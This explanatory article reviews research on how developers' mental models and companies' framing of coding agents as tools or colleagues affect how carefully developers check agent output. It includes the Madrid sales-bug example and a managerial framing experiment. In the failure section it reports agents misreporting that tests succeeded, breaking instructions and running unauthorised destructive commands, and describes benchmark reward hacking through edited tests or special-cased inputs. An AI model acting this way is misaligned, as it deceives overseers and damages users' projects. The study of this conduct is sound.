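# How developers' beliefs about coding agents affect their oversight of agent output

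## What a coding agent does and what its overseer has to catch

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software task, edits files, runs commands and reads the results with limited human direction. Examples include Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and the coding agent in Copilot, made by the code-hosting company GitHub. Earlier AI assistants finished a line as the developer typed it, or answered in a chat window with code that the developer had to paste in. With an agent, Anthropic says, the developer can "watch, redirect, or step away" while it makes the changes.

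Stepping away from a coding agent is risky because agents make mistakes that somebody has to catch. Oversight is everything a person does to direct, watch, check and correct an agent. Some developers think of an agent as a tool, others as a junior colleague or something close to magic. It seems plausible that these beliefs affect how carefully they check its work.

### One task, from request to merge

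Suppose a shop in Madrid has a program that adds up each month's sales. One of its automated tests fails because the program counts an order from half past midnight on 1 February in January's total. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it.

The agent reads the test and then the report code, which takes its dates from a server clock set to UTC, an hour behind Madrid in winter. It drafts a plan to convert each order's time to local time before sorting orders into months. It edits one file, then asks to run the command that starts the test suite, and the developer approves. The tests pass. The agent opens a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review before being merged into the main code. A person reads the changes, a step called code review, and merges them.

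Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". It presents the sequence as one case of a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, verifies the results, and repeats. On a bigger job, the agent can chain dozens of actions.

Products differ in how much damage an agent could do while it works. Claude Code can run any command the developer could when it is started on the developer's own machine. Copilot's agent works on a separate copy of the code in an isolated cloud environment and cannot merge or deploy anything. According to GitHub's *Using the Copilot Coding Agent*, its work always ends with a pull request that a human must approve.

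There are four points at which the developer can step in, a division that comes from interviews with developers by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*:

1. Setting limits beforehand. The developer writes standing instructions, such as "never touch the live order database", in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, and chooses which commands may run without a request.
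2. Planning together. Claude Code has a mode in which it explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. A developer who reads "convert to local time" can ask about daylight saving here, when the question costs one sentence.
3. Watching it work. The developer follows the agent's actions as they happen and can interrupt at any moment. Action approval belongs here: deciding whether an agent may run a command, read a file or take another step it has asked to take.
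4. Reviewing afterwards. The developer reads the changed code, tries it out, and accepts it or sends it back.

Software has begun to take over part of the third job. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a classifier, a separate automatic check, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the developer. The timing of a review also matters. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo. It has no such copy of a remote database or a live website, so it is too late to review actions on those afterwards.

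### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the sales fix goes wrong. It could do so in three quite different ways.

The first is an honest error. The agent adds a fixed hour to every order's time. That is right in February and wrong in July, when Madrid is two hours ahead of UTC. The only test uses a February date, so it passes. ("Honest" describes code that attempts the real task. It makes no claim about motives.)

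A shortcut is a change that passes the visible check without doing the intended task. The agent might edit the test to expect the wrong total, or add a line that returns the right answer only for that order.

The overseer also has to catch unsafe changes and actions, which can do harm whether or not the task succeeds. Here the agent runs a reset command against the live order database to get clean data for the test.

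Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give some idea of how failures look in real use. They took 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 projects and used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. When two experts checked a sample of 200, they judged 93% of the episodes genuine. One episode could fall under several headings:

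| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Botched a command | 3% |

Faulty code, misread requests and wrong diagnoses are honest errors. Agents also broke instructions, sometimes trivially, by asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to, and sometimes seriously, by running destructive commands that nobody had authorised. Misreporting deserves particular attention from an overseer. Agents said that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded when the next turn of the conversation showed they had not, and a developer who reviews by reading the agent's summary will carry that mistake into later work.

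Most of these episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.5% of them, the harm was limited to wasted effort and lost trust, and only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The damage stayed low partly because developers stepped in. In the 1,504 episodes with a logged resolution, the agent corrected itself only after the developer pushed back in 91% of cases and on its own in 3%.

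A bigger limitation is that an episode enters this data only if a developer complained, so the data omits errors that nobody noticed and errors that developers fixed by hand without complaining. None of the seven headings covers shortcuts, perhaps because developers don't complain about shortcuts that succeed.

The evidence on shortcuts comes from benchmarks. ImpossibleBench, which *Truthgate* (2026) describes and builds on, rewrites ordinary coding tasks so that only a shortcut can pass the tests. Leading models often pass by modifying the tests, redefining what counts as "equal" in the code, or writing special cases for the tested inputs.

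*SpecBench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent can solve properly. Agents see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combine the same features the way a real user would. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests. Scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, or gaming a measure. That seems too strong, since an agent that tried and failed to make two features work together would leave the same gap. Either way, the overseer has to catch a silent defect, which is a fault in code that passes the available tests.

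### What people believe and what others tell them

A mental model is a person's working belief about what a system is, what it can do and how it fails. A framing is a description of the system that someone else gives them. Researchers can assign framings. For example, they can show two groups of reviewers the same pull request, tell one group that a program generated it and the other that it came from "Alex, our AI teammate", and count the errors each group finds. If the reviewers are randomly assigned, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the description. Researchers would still not know whether the description changed anyone's mental model. A developer who has used coding agents daily for a year may ignore it.

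Companies also use colleague framing for their agents, presenting the AI as a worker with a name, a role or a place in the team. In its guide to its agent, GitHub recommends thinking of it as "a junior developer who never sleeps", and in a separate post says it "works like a teammate". Anthropic advises users to imagine delegating to "a capable colleague" and then to "trust Claude to figure out the details".

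Two other framings leave the AI off the team, but they have nearly opposite implications for oversight. Plain-tool framing presents the AI as an instrument whose output is the user's responsibility, just as an accountant is responsible for a wrong total in a spreadsheet. Magic framing presents it as a device that simply works, by means nobody needs to understand. The accountant has every reason to learn where spreadsheets go wrong, while someone who sees magic has no particular place to look for a fault and may not expect one. An experiment on one framing therefore does not test the other. For example, comparing "tool" with "colleague" does not test magical beliefs, whichever group does better.

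### Trust is not acceptance

Trust is probably the most common word in this area and the least carefully used. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 1995 model by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. That willingness depends on how able, well-meaning and principled the other party seems.

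Reliance is the act of using an agent's output or letting its action go ahead. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong and that the person should have checked or rejected. In older research on machines, *Humans and Automation* describes both misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it. A developer who rewrites every correct line by hand is also making a mistake, though a less alarming one.

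Baltes and colleagues object that software engineering researchers often infer that developers trust an assistant because they accept many of its suggestions. Some of the studies they criticise have co-authors at Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which have a commercial interest in adoption. The field is also vague about what trust means. Of 2,670 papers from leading software engineering venues between 2022 and 2024, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of those defined it, and one referred to an established model of trust.

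Their main argument is that trust is an attitude, while acceptance is a behaviour with many causes. Two developers might each accept nine suggestions in ten, one because they think the agent is nearly always right and the other, despite serious doubts, because a release is due in an hour. A warning about the agent's error rate might change the first developer's behaviour but not the second's.

Acceptance also doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. Lee and See, in their 2004 model of trust in automation, use "calibration" for the match between trust and a system's real capabilities. They also define resolution, which is how far trust shifts when the capabilities shift, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system or particular situations. A developer who lets an agent write tests freely but checks every line that touches payments has fairly specific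 trust, which an overall acceptance rate would not show.

A developer who has little trust in an agent's output may still accept it because they trust the surrounding tests and reviews to catch mistakes. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering". Responsibility can also become unclear, since a bug might be the fault of the developer who used the assistant, the reviewer who approved the change or the team whose tests missed it. The bug often surfaces late, when it is someone else's problem. All this could make accepting AI code feel safer than it is, though Baltes and colleagues argue this from how software teams work and did not measure it.

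Behaviour can still be useful evidence. Baltes and colleagues cite the view that it can stand in for trust when researchers compare two treatments, such as two ways of presenting the same suggestions. Even then, a difference in behaviour does not establish that trust caused it.

### Complacency

Attention can slip for reasons that have little to do with whether people think of an agent as a colleague, a tool or magic. Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a usually reliable machine less closely than one should. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic demonstration. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability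 stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at spotting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The lapse therefore occurred only when the routine behaved steadily and people had something else to do. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also ties complacency to competing tasks. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices.

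A developer who answers messages while an agent works is clearly in a similar position, but the errors take different skills to spot. A glance at the right moment is enough to catch a malfunction in a simulated cockpit, while a developer has to read the sales code and know something about time zones to notice the fixed hour.

### From belief to detection

For a belief about an agent to change what its overseer catches, it would have to work through something like this chain:

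belief → felt responsibility → attention → checking → detection

In the sales example, a developer thinks of the agent as a capable colleague. She half feels that the colleague is responsible for the dates, so she glances at the pull request between meetings. She confirms that the tests pass but doesn't open the date code, so the fixed hour gets through her review.

Any link can fail. Another developer might feel wholly responsible but be too tired to concentrate, or read every line but not know about daylight saving. Other causes also matter. Complacency affects attention, and a company rule that two people must read every change affects checking, whatever either of them believes. Outcomes can also change beliefs. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, how a risk turns out changes how trustworthy the other party seems, so a wrong sales total in July may change the belief that led the developer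 to miss it. A survey that finds a correlation between beliefs and checking cannot by itself show which came first.

Describing the last link requires numbers. Suppose researchers plant 10 errors in some code, and a reviewer flags 8 items, 5 of which are real errors.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer caught: 5 / 10 = 0.50.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that were real errors: 5 / 8 = 0.625.
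- F1 combines the two: 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 0.625 / 1.125, or about 0.56.

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. If 10 of 40 lines of code contain one error each, a reviewer who flags every line gets perfect recall but a precision of 0.25, while one who flags a single obvious error gets perfect precision but a recall of 0.10. F1 is low in both cases, at 0.40 and 0.18. It also weights missed errors and false alarms equally, which suits security work poorly, because one missed error can do far more harm than an afternoon of false alarms.

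Measuring recall, the share of errors that reviewers catch, requires knowing how many errors there are. Unlike researchers who plant errors, a team reviewing real pull requests doesn't know this number, which is one reason studies of everyday work use acceptance rates and complaints instead.

The scores also help to distinguish better error detection from a greater readiness to flag code. Suppose a second reviewer, under a different framing, flags 12 items in the same code and 6 are real errors. Recall rises to 0.60, precision falls to 0.50, and F1 is almost unchanged at 0.55. That reviewer caught one more error but raised three more false alarms. If an experiment reported only recall, the framing would seem to have improved error checking, when it may only have made people flag more.

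## What developers say coding agents are

Developers have described AI coding tools to researchers as teachers, interns, search engines and rubber ducks. These descriptions are the most direct evidence of what developers believe about these tools. Almost all come from surveys and interviews, many of them done before coding agents were common, and the answers seem to depend a good deal on how the researchers asked.

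### Junior colleague or teacher

*From Teacher to Colleague* (Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk, 2025) uses responses from 3,380 people who code as part of their work. They took part in the 2024 edition of an annual worldwide developer survey run by JetBrains, which makes software for programmers and employs all three researchers. Respondents said what roles they saw AI tools for developers as playing. They could choose several from a list of 13, write in their own, or choose "none of the above".

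For each role, the researchers estimated an odds ratio, which compares two odds. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here, a ratio above 1 means that developers with more coding experience were more likely to choose the role, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely.

| Role | Odds ratio per unit of experience | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
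| None of the above | 1.38 | 1.18–1.61 |
| Junior colleague | 1.17 | 1.05–1.30 |
| Content generator | 1.09 | 1.03–1.15 |
| Assistant | 1.00 | 0.96–1.03 |
| Tool | 0.99 | 0.96–1.03 |
| Teacher | 0.88 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Senior colleague | 0.88 | 0.76–1.01 |

If 10% of developers at some level of experience choose "junior colleague", their odds of choosing it are 10/90, or 0.111. One more unit of experience multiplies the odds by 1.17, to 0.130, which corresponds to 11.5% of developers. A five-unit increase multiplies the original odds by 1.17 five times, to 0.244, which corresponds to about 20%.

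How big that effect is depends on the size of a unit, which Zakharov and colleagues do not define. If a unit is one year, twenty years of experience would multiply the odds by 23, which is hard to believe. A unit is more likely to be a band such as "6–10 years", so five units would cover most of a career. The paper also doesn't report how many people chose each role, so the ratio of 1.17 could mean a rise from 2% to 2.3% or from 10% to 11.5%.

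"Junior colleague" and "teacher" both make the AI sound like a person. The difference between them matters for oversight because people expect to correct a junior colleague but expect a teacher to correct them. A study that grouped both under "colleague framing" could mix people inclined to check the AI's output with people inclined to defer to it.

Coding experience was most strongly associated with choosing "none of the above". Zakharov and colleagues suggest that some experienced developers are sceptical of AI and see no useful role for it. That is plausible, because developers who merely disliked the human-sounding roles could have picked "tool". Experienced developers had also not tried fewer AI tools than others, as the correlation between coding experience and the number of tools tried was practically zero.

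The survey ran in May and June 2024, before agents were widely used. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) dates the mainstream use of agents to the release of Claude Code in February 2025. Most respondents were therefore probably thinking of autocomplete and chat assistants, which gave them much less to oversee.

### Tools, assistants and teammates

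In a smaller study of roles, *AI in Software Engineering* (Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk, 2025), the same JetBrains team re-examined 38 interviews from spring 2024 in which programmers were asked to define AI. About 80% called it a machine, software or a tool. Some of them thought of it as a clever search engine, others as something that recognises patterns and automates tasks. The other 20%, about eight people, used human terms such as "colleague", "companion" or "assistant".

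Less experienced programmers tended to describe the AI as a teacher or an expert, while more experienced ones often compared it to an intern or a junior engineer whose work still needs review.

People who saw the AI as a tool also set stricter technical standards, for instance on invented answers and code style, and were more likely to stop using it if it fell short. People who saw it as a teammate were more tolerant of its limitations, much as they were with human colleagues. This is one of the few findings in which how people describe the AI is associated with something close to oversight. But the teammate group was tiny, and people can tolerate errors and still find them, as a lead developer might with an intern's bugs.

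In January 2025 the team followed up with an online survey of 102 people who had agreed to take part in JetBrains research. The most common choices were "assistant" (70) and "tool" (69). Far fewer people chose "teacher" or either kind of colleague. When the researchers grouped roles that the same people tended to choose, "assistant" was close to "tool", while "mentor", "teacher" and "colleague" formed a separate cluster.

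The 20% figure from the interviews seems unreliable because the researchers counted "assistant" as a human term, while the survey respondents seem to have used it more like another word for a tool. Grouping the interviews the way the respondents grouped the roles would probably leave fewer than eight interviewees who see agents as human-like.

The survey also found that people who assigned more roles to AI rated it as more useful, with a correlation of 0.59. Zakharov and colleagues conclude that mental models directly influence adoption. The survey can't show that, because people who find AI useful for more jobs will also assign it more roles.

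They also suggest that developers may supervise an AI appropriately if a company presents it as a junior developer, but over-rely on it if the company presents it as an expert. This hypothesis is sensible, but they did not test it.

### Detectives and coaches

Surveys with a fixed list of roles limit respondents to the words on that list. *Bug Detective and Quality Coach* (Buono, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) instead used six workshops at three universities in southern Italy, where groups of up to ten people discussed realistic scenarios for about two hours. The scenarios involved two AI features in a code editor, one that looks for bugs and one that judges how readable the code is.

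The participants wanted the bug finder to act like a detective that interrupts only for critical problems, shows its evidence and indicates how confident it is. They wanted the readability checker to act more like a coach, giving advice that fits the person and the project and builds up over time.

The same people, in the same session, had different mental models of two features of one editor. This is a good reason to doubt that a developer has a single belief about "the AI".

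The detective model could also weaken oversight, because a developer who expects warnings about every critical problem may take silence to mean that there are none. If the bug finder reported nothing about the fixed hour in the Madrid sales code, such a developer might not look any further. The workshops did not test this.

The 58 participants were 40 students and 18 professional developers, with an average age of 25. They were also describing tools that check a person's code, whereas developers have to check a coding agent's output themselves.

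### How developers describe agents

Evidence about agents themselves begins in 2025. Between August and October of that year, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents on tasks they chose themselves and surveyed another 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). All had at least three years of professional experience. "Vibing", or vibe coding, means letting the AI write the software without carefully reviewing the code.

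The developers described coding agents in many ways. One treated the agent as "a smart kid that knows nothing about you and the outside world", so spelled everything out. Another compared using it to questioning a co-developer without fear of being judged. Several talked about rubber ducking, a programmer's habit of explaining a problem aloud to a toy duck to spot the mistake. One said using the agent felt like driving a Formula 1 car, with a lot of traffic jams.

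These images have little in common except that the developer stays in charge. None of the 99 survey respondents said that agents could replace human expertise or decision making, and 12 said they could not. Twenty-three said agents were unsuitable for producing code in one go without changes or verification, while five said they were suitable. One developer said they reviewed everything independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables".

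When observed, developers typically kept control by giving the agent one or two steps at a time, with a median of 1.8 per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working on tasks within their expertise. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation. They did not necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour sceptically. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing system.

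The three who relied on watching the program run were therefore the least equipped to judge its code. One was building a login system and checked it through the user interface, which can look fine even if the system stores passwords unsafely.

With so few people, the split could be a coincidence, but it suggests that how well a developer knows the area they are working in may matter more for review than what they call the agent. The figure of nine in 13 may also overstate how carefully developers usually review, because each one was explaining their work to researchers on a video call, and most people read more carefully when others are watching.

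The survey sample leans towards enthusiasts. Huang and colleagues invited 4,141 people who had been active around AI projects on GitHub, and about 6% responded. The respondents' insistence on control is more striking because one might expect enthusiasts to be the first to give it up. Their praise for agents, however, is weak evidence of what developers in general think.

### Where the junior developer comparison breaks down

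In its guide, GitHub recommends thinking of its agent as a junior developer, and experienced developers often make the same comparison. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, tested how well the comparison holds by interviewing 15 developers, most of whom used agents daily and had supervised juniors several times. The interviewees wanted juniors to learn largely the same things that developers ask of agents in their standing instructions.

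The main difference was initiative. Supervisors expect juniors to ask for help, pick up the team's unwritten rules by watching, and learn from feedback in reviews and conversations.

Reviewing an agent's code is less likely to prevent future mistakes than reviewing a junior developer's. A senior developer who explains a time zone bug to a junior can reasonably hope never to see it again, but with an agent the explanation may be lost unless someone writes it down where the agent will read it next time. One developer in the study by Huang and colleagues fixed code by hand partly to avoid re-explaining everything later. A reviewer who checks less each month because "the junior is learning" would be relying on the weakest part of the comparison between agents and juniors.

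### Who should do what in 2026

The newest evidence is the survey by Ververs and colleagues, which ran in August and September 2026. It has 242 usable responses, 171 of them from people who use coding agents at least monthly. The survey did not ask them to pick a role for the agent. It listed 19 tasks and asked who should do each, from the human alone to the agent alone. These are the answers of the agent users for five tasks that bear on oversight:

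| Task | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests and similar tools | 15% | 19% | 66% |

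The gap between the first and third rows is the most interesting result. Nearly everyone wants a human to make the final decision, but opinion is evenly divided on who should do the review. If a developer bases the final decision on the agent's own review, human judgment adds little beyond formal approval. Among the 69 respondents who don't use agents, 51% assigned the review mainly to the human and 18% mainly to the agent.

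Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers are accountable for an agent's mistakes. Yet 36% of users also agreed that for many tasks they trust their AI tools more than themselves, while 47% disagreed. A developer can hold both beliefs, so feeling accountable may not lead them to catch the agent's mistakes. For example, feeling responsible for the sales report gives a developer little reason to second-guess the agent's date code if they think the agent understands dates better than they do.

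The survey also asked how people would like to work with an agent, and 154 answered in their own words. The most common form of collaboration was asking the agent questions until the code made sense. The next most common was being in charge of the agent in some way. One person used the agent as "an assistant and advisor" but kept the final say.

Other developers described themselves instead of the agent, as an orchestrator, a product owner who also does quality control, or someone who wants to be as high up the org chart as possible. One feared that reviewing would get so dull that they would "just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

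Developers' preferred style of working with agents also depended on the task. The survey described one style as a clean division of labour, with results to inspect at the end, and the other as solving the task "hand-in-hand". About a third of agent users leaned towards working hand-in-hand on a familiar task that was easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements.

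One reason for caution is that Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who gave a country worked in Germany, though answers from elsewhere were similar. Another is that the questions about tasks asked who *should* do the work. A developer who believes that humans should make the final judgment may still merge an agent's code without judging it carefully.

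Researchers disagree about the right description too. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) notes a shift among software engineering researchers from viewing agents as isolated coding tools to treating them as team members. Ververs and colleagues write that "Agents are tools," although they also discuss collaboration.

### Trust in the checks

Developers may care less about what an agent is than about the checks its output goes through before it reaches customers. Scholl, Lammert and Betz (2026) interviewed 26 professional developers in six countries and found support for trust laundering, an idea Baltes and colleagues had argued for but not measured. The developers trusted the checks around the AI more than the AI itself. These checks came in layers, from testing whether the code works, to reviewing how it fits the system's architecture, to checking whether it follows the team's design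 principles.

Layering checks can be a good strategy. A developer who thinks the agent is unreliable and has excellent tests may ship safer code than one who trusts the agent and has no tests. But extra layers help only if they catch different mistakes. The fixed hour in the Madrid code passes the February test. An architecture review might cover whether the conversion belongs in that file, and a check of design principles might cover whether the function is too long, but none of these checks covers July, when daylight saving time makes the fixed hour wrong.

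The layers may also be less independent than they look. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, two thirds of agent users wanted the agent to do most of the implementing and testing. If the agent writes both the date code and its test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

Scholl and colleagues also report that developers with different mental models of AI tended to trust it in different ways, and that some developers stayed ambivalent. The interviews can't show whether the mental models or the patterns of trust came first.

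### What a chosen word leaves out

In the smaller JetBrains survey, 70 of 102 people chose "assistant" and 69 chose "tool", so at least 37 chose both. Because of this overlap, researchers can't sort respondents into a "tool" group and an "assistant" group and compare how well each reviews code. Someone who chose several roles might hold different beliefs in different situations, or one vague belief that fits all of those roles.

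Neither JetBrains survey listed "magic", or any other option for a system that just works by means nobody needs to understand. Low numbers for "teacher" or "senior colleague" therefore don't measure how common that belief is.

Social pressure can also affect how developers answer surveys. The developers Scholl and colleagues interviewed described shame around adopting AI, and what the researchers call compliance theatre. Someone who is embarrassed about relying on an agent has a reason to call it "just a tool", however they use it at work.

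Calling an agent a "junior colleague" suggests that a developer will review its work, but developers do not always act on what they tell an interviewer. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched software engineers code with an AI assistant. None of the engineers asked for security in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant risks in an interview.

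## What happens to error checking when an AI is presented as a colleague

The words developers use for an agent are weak evidence of how well they check its work, partly because people who choose different words also differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid that problem by assigning the words in an experiment. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers identical documents and told them the writer was an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Wiles is at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the consultancy BCG's research institute.

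On average, the AI-employee label made no difference to how well managers caught errors. But it seemed to make managers worse at catching them if their companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts.

### One set of documents, three authors

Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. In a first survey, 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a "work chart" of who does what, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

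The paper's hypothetical example of an AI employee, Heath Ledger, works in a finance department and has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a human manager must approve every payment.

About a week after the survey, 857 managers came back for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The State of Brand, a trade publication, gives two examples of the errors: an entry-level job that required more than ten years' experience, and a budget that said a contract would cut costs when the attached spreadsheet showed them rising.

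Only the introduction varied. Finance managers read one of these accounts:

- **AI tool.** "You used an AI tool" to draft the budgets, and you started using it recently.
- **AI employee.** ALEX-3, "your AI employee", drafted them. It joined your team six months ago as a direct report and appears on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee.** Alex drafted them. Alex also joined six months ago, reports to you and appears on the chart.

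The first two accounts differ in more than the label. The tool is new to the manager, while ALEX-3 has been around for half a year, and people may well check a new tool more closely whatever they call it. The first account also makes the manager the author of the drafts. This difference in authorship is arguably part of colleague framing, unlike the difference in familiarity.

### No effect on average, a drop in one group

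The main measure was F1, which combines recall (the share of errors caught) and precision (the share of flags that were correct). The average F1 in the AI-tool group was 0.48. The AI-employee label changed it by −0.003, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The results look different for managers at companies with AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome at companies with AI on the chart | Average with "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Change with "human employee" |
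|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Recall | 0.37 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Asked for further review at a risk to themselves | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Share of responsibility given to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
| Share of responsibility given to their team | 21% | +3 points | +7 points |

Managers' recall and precision both fell when the AI was labelled an employee. They seem to have got worse at telling errors from correct text, because if they had only become more reluctant to flag things, precision should have stayed the same or risen. The share of responsibility they gave to the AI system rose by 8 points, from 19%.

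At companies without AI on the organisation chart, the AI-employee label changed F1 by about +0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wiles and colleagues argue that the label affects behaviour only when it is credible. A manager who has never seen an AI on an organisation chart can dismiss the label as a figure of speech.

Companies may hope that the label will make staff keener on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that managers gave AI agents human traits partly to encourage acceptance. The experiment found no effect on managers' wish to adopt AI tools, but about 90% of the AI-tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase.

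### Whose mistake it is

Wiles and colleagues explain the drop through responsibility. Their argument has three steps:

1. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is its author. If a figure is wrong, she made the mistake, so she checks before signing.
2. A manager who receives a budget from an employee is supervising someone else's work. A wrong figure feels like the employee's mistake. She still has the formal right to approve the budget, but she leaves more of the work of getting it right to whoever produced it.
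3. A company can discipline, retrain or dismiss a human employee. It can't do this to an AI in any ordinary sense, so the responsibility that managers pass to it ends up with nobody. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", a gap between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible.

Wiles told HCAMag in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that if you start "calling your spreadsheet Steve", you might eventually be convinced that Steve made the mistake. Something like this already happens with an AI agent called Kevin, which one manager described to the researchers. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when something goes wrong at that manager's workplace, the question is "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

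The human-employee group tests the second step. If managers saw any employee's work as someone else's responsibility, they would have checked Alex's drafts as loosely as ALEX-3's, but they didn't. Across all companies, the human label left F1 practically unchanged. At companies with AI on the chart, managers who thought a human had written the drafts scored slightly higher than the AI-tool group and took more responsibility, though these differences are noisy. Delegation alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

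The third step explains why passing responsibility to an AI is a problem, but not why managers would do it. If nobody can discipline ALEX-3, the manager who signs off its budget is the obvious person to blame for a mistake, and so has a reason to check harder. According to HCAMag, managers also tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. But they could assume the same about Alex.

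The responsibility figures also don't show whether the shift in responsibility caused the poor checking or resulted from it. Managers divided responsibility after they had finished reviewing, when the researchers asked "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?" A manager who knows she skimmed the budgets has a motive to blame the AI.

### Asking for a second reviewer

After the review, managers could also ask for someone else to check the documents. When asking carried no penalty, nearly everyone asked. The researchers then offered a version in which a manager who asked would gain three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lose three if she had caught more than half. At companies with AI on the organizational chart, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers who asked from about 50% to 72%.

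Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road". Heil (2026), in a blog post also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describes a newer version of the paper in which the authors call this a "hot potato" effect. They suggest that asking for another review protects a manager by leaving a record that she did not sign off alone.

But in this experiment a request was also a bet on the manager's own performance. Managers caught about 40% of the errors on average, so most had probably missed more than half and were right to ask. At companies with AI on the org chart, labelling the AI an employee made managers' decisions about whether to ask match their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. Some managers may have asked to shift responsibility, while others may have realised that they had done a poor job.

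Whether extra reviews would make up for weaker checking depends on the second reviewer. Suppose that the second reviewer catches 37% of the errors that remain, and that the managers who ask for help have missed no more or fewer errors than the others:

- With the AI-tool label, the manager catches 37% of errors and half the documents get a second review. The total is 37 + 0.50 × 0.37 × 63, or about 49%.
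- With the AI-employee label, the manager catches 30% and 72% of the documents get a second review. The total is 30 + 0.72 × 0.37 × 70, or again about 49%.

On these assumptions, the only loss is the time for 22 more reviews per 100. If the label also affects the second reviewer, who then catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total caught in the second case falls to about 45%. The experiment had no second reviewer, so it can't show which assumption is more realistic.

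### How much weight the result can bear

The average result is fairly solid. The subgroup result is much less so, for several reasons.

Researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance, so it matters whether they planned the comparison. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for further review among the outcomes, and says the groups would be balanced by field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts, but the full analysis plan is not public. Heil reports that the split by organisation chart was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

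In their favour, the researchers asked about organisation charts before the experiment and have a reason to expect the split to matter. They also split managers by daily AI use, company size and whether they worked in the technology industry, but none of these splits produced the same pattern.

The estimates are also imprecise. The paper's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. These are the 95% intervals for how much the effect of the AI-employee label differed between companies with and without AI on the chart:

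| Outcome | Difference in effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.08 | −0.16 to −0.01 |
| Requests for further review, with stakes | +25 points | +8 to +42 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | −10 points | −20 to +0.4 points |

Of the three results, the increase in requests has the strongest evidence. The difference in F1 could be twice the estimate or close to zero, and the interval for responsibility includes zero. If 23% of the managers with an F1 score worked at companies with AI on the chart, the F1 result is based on roughly 55 people per label.

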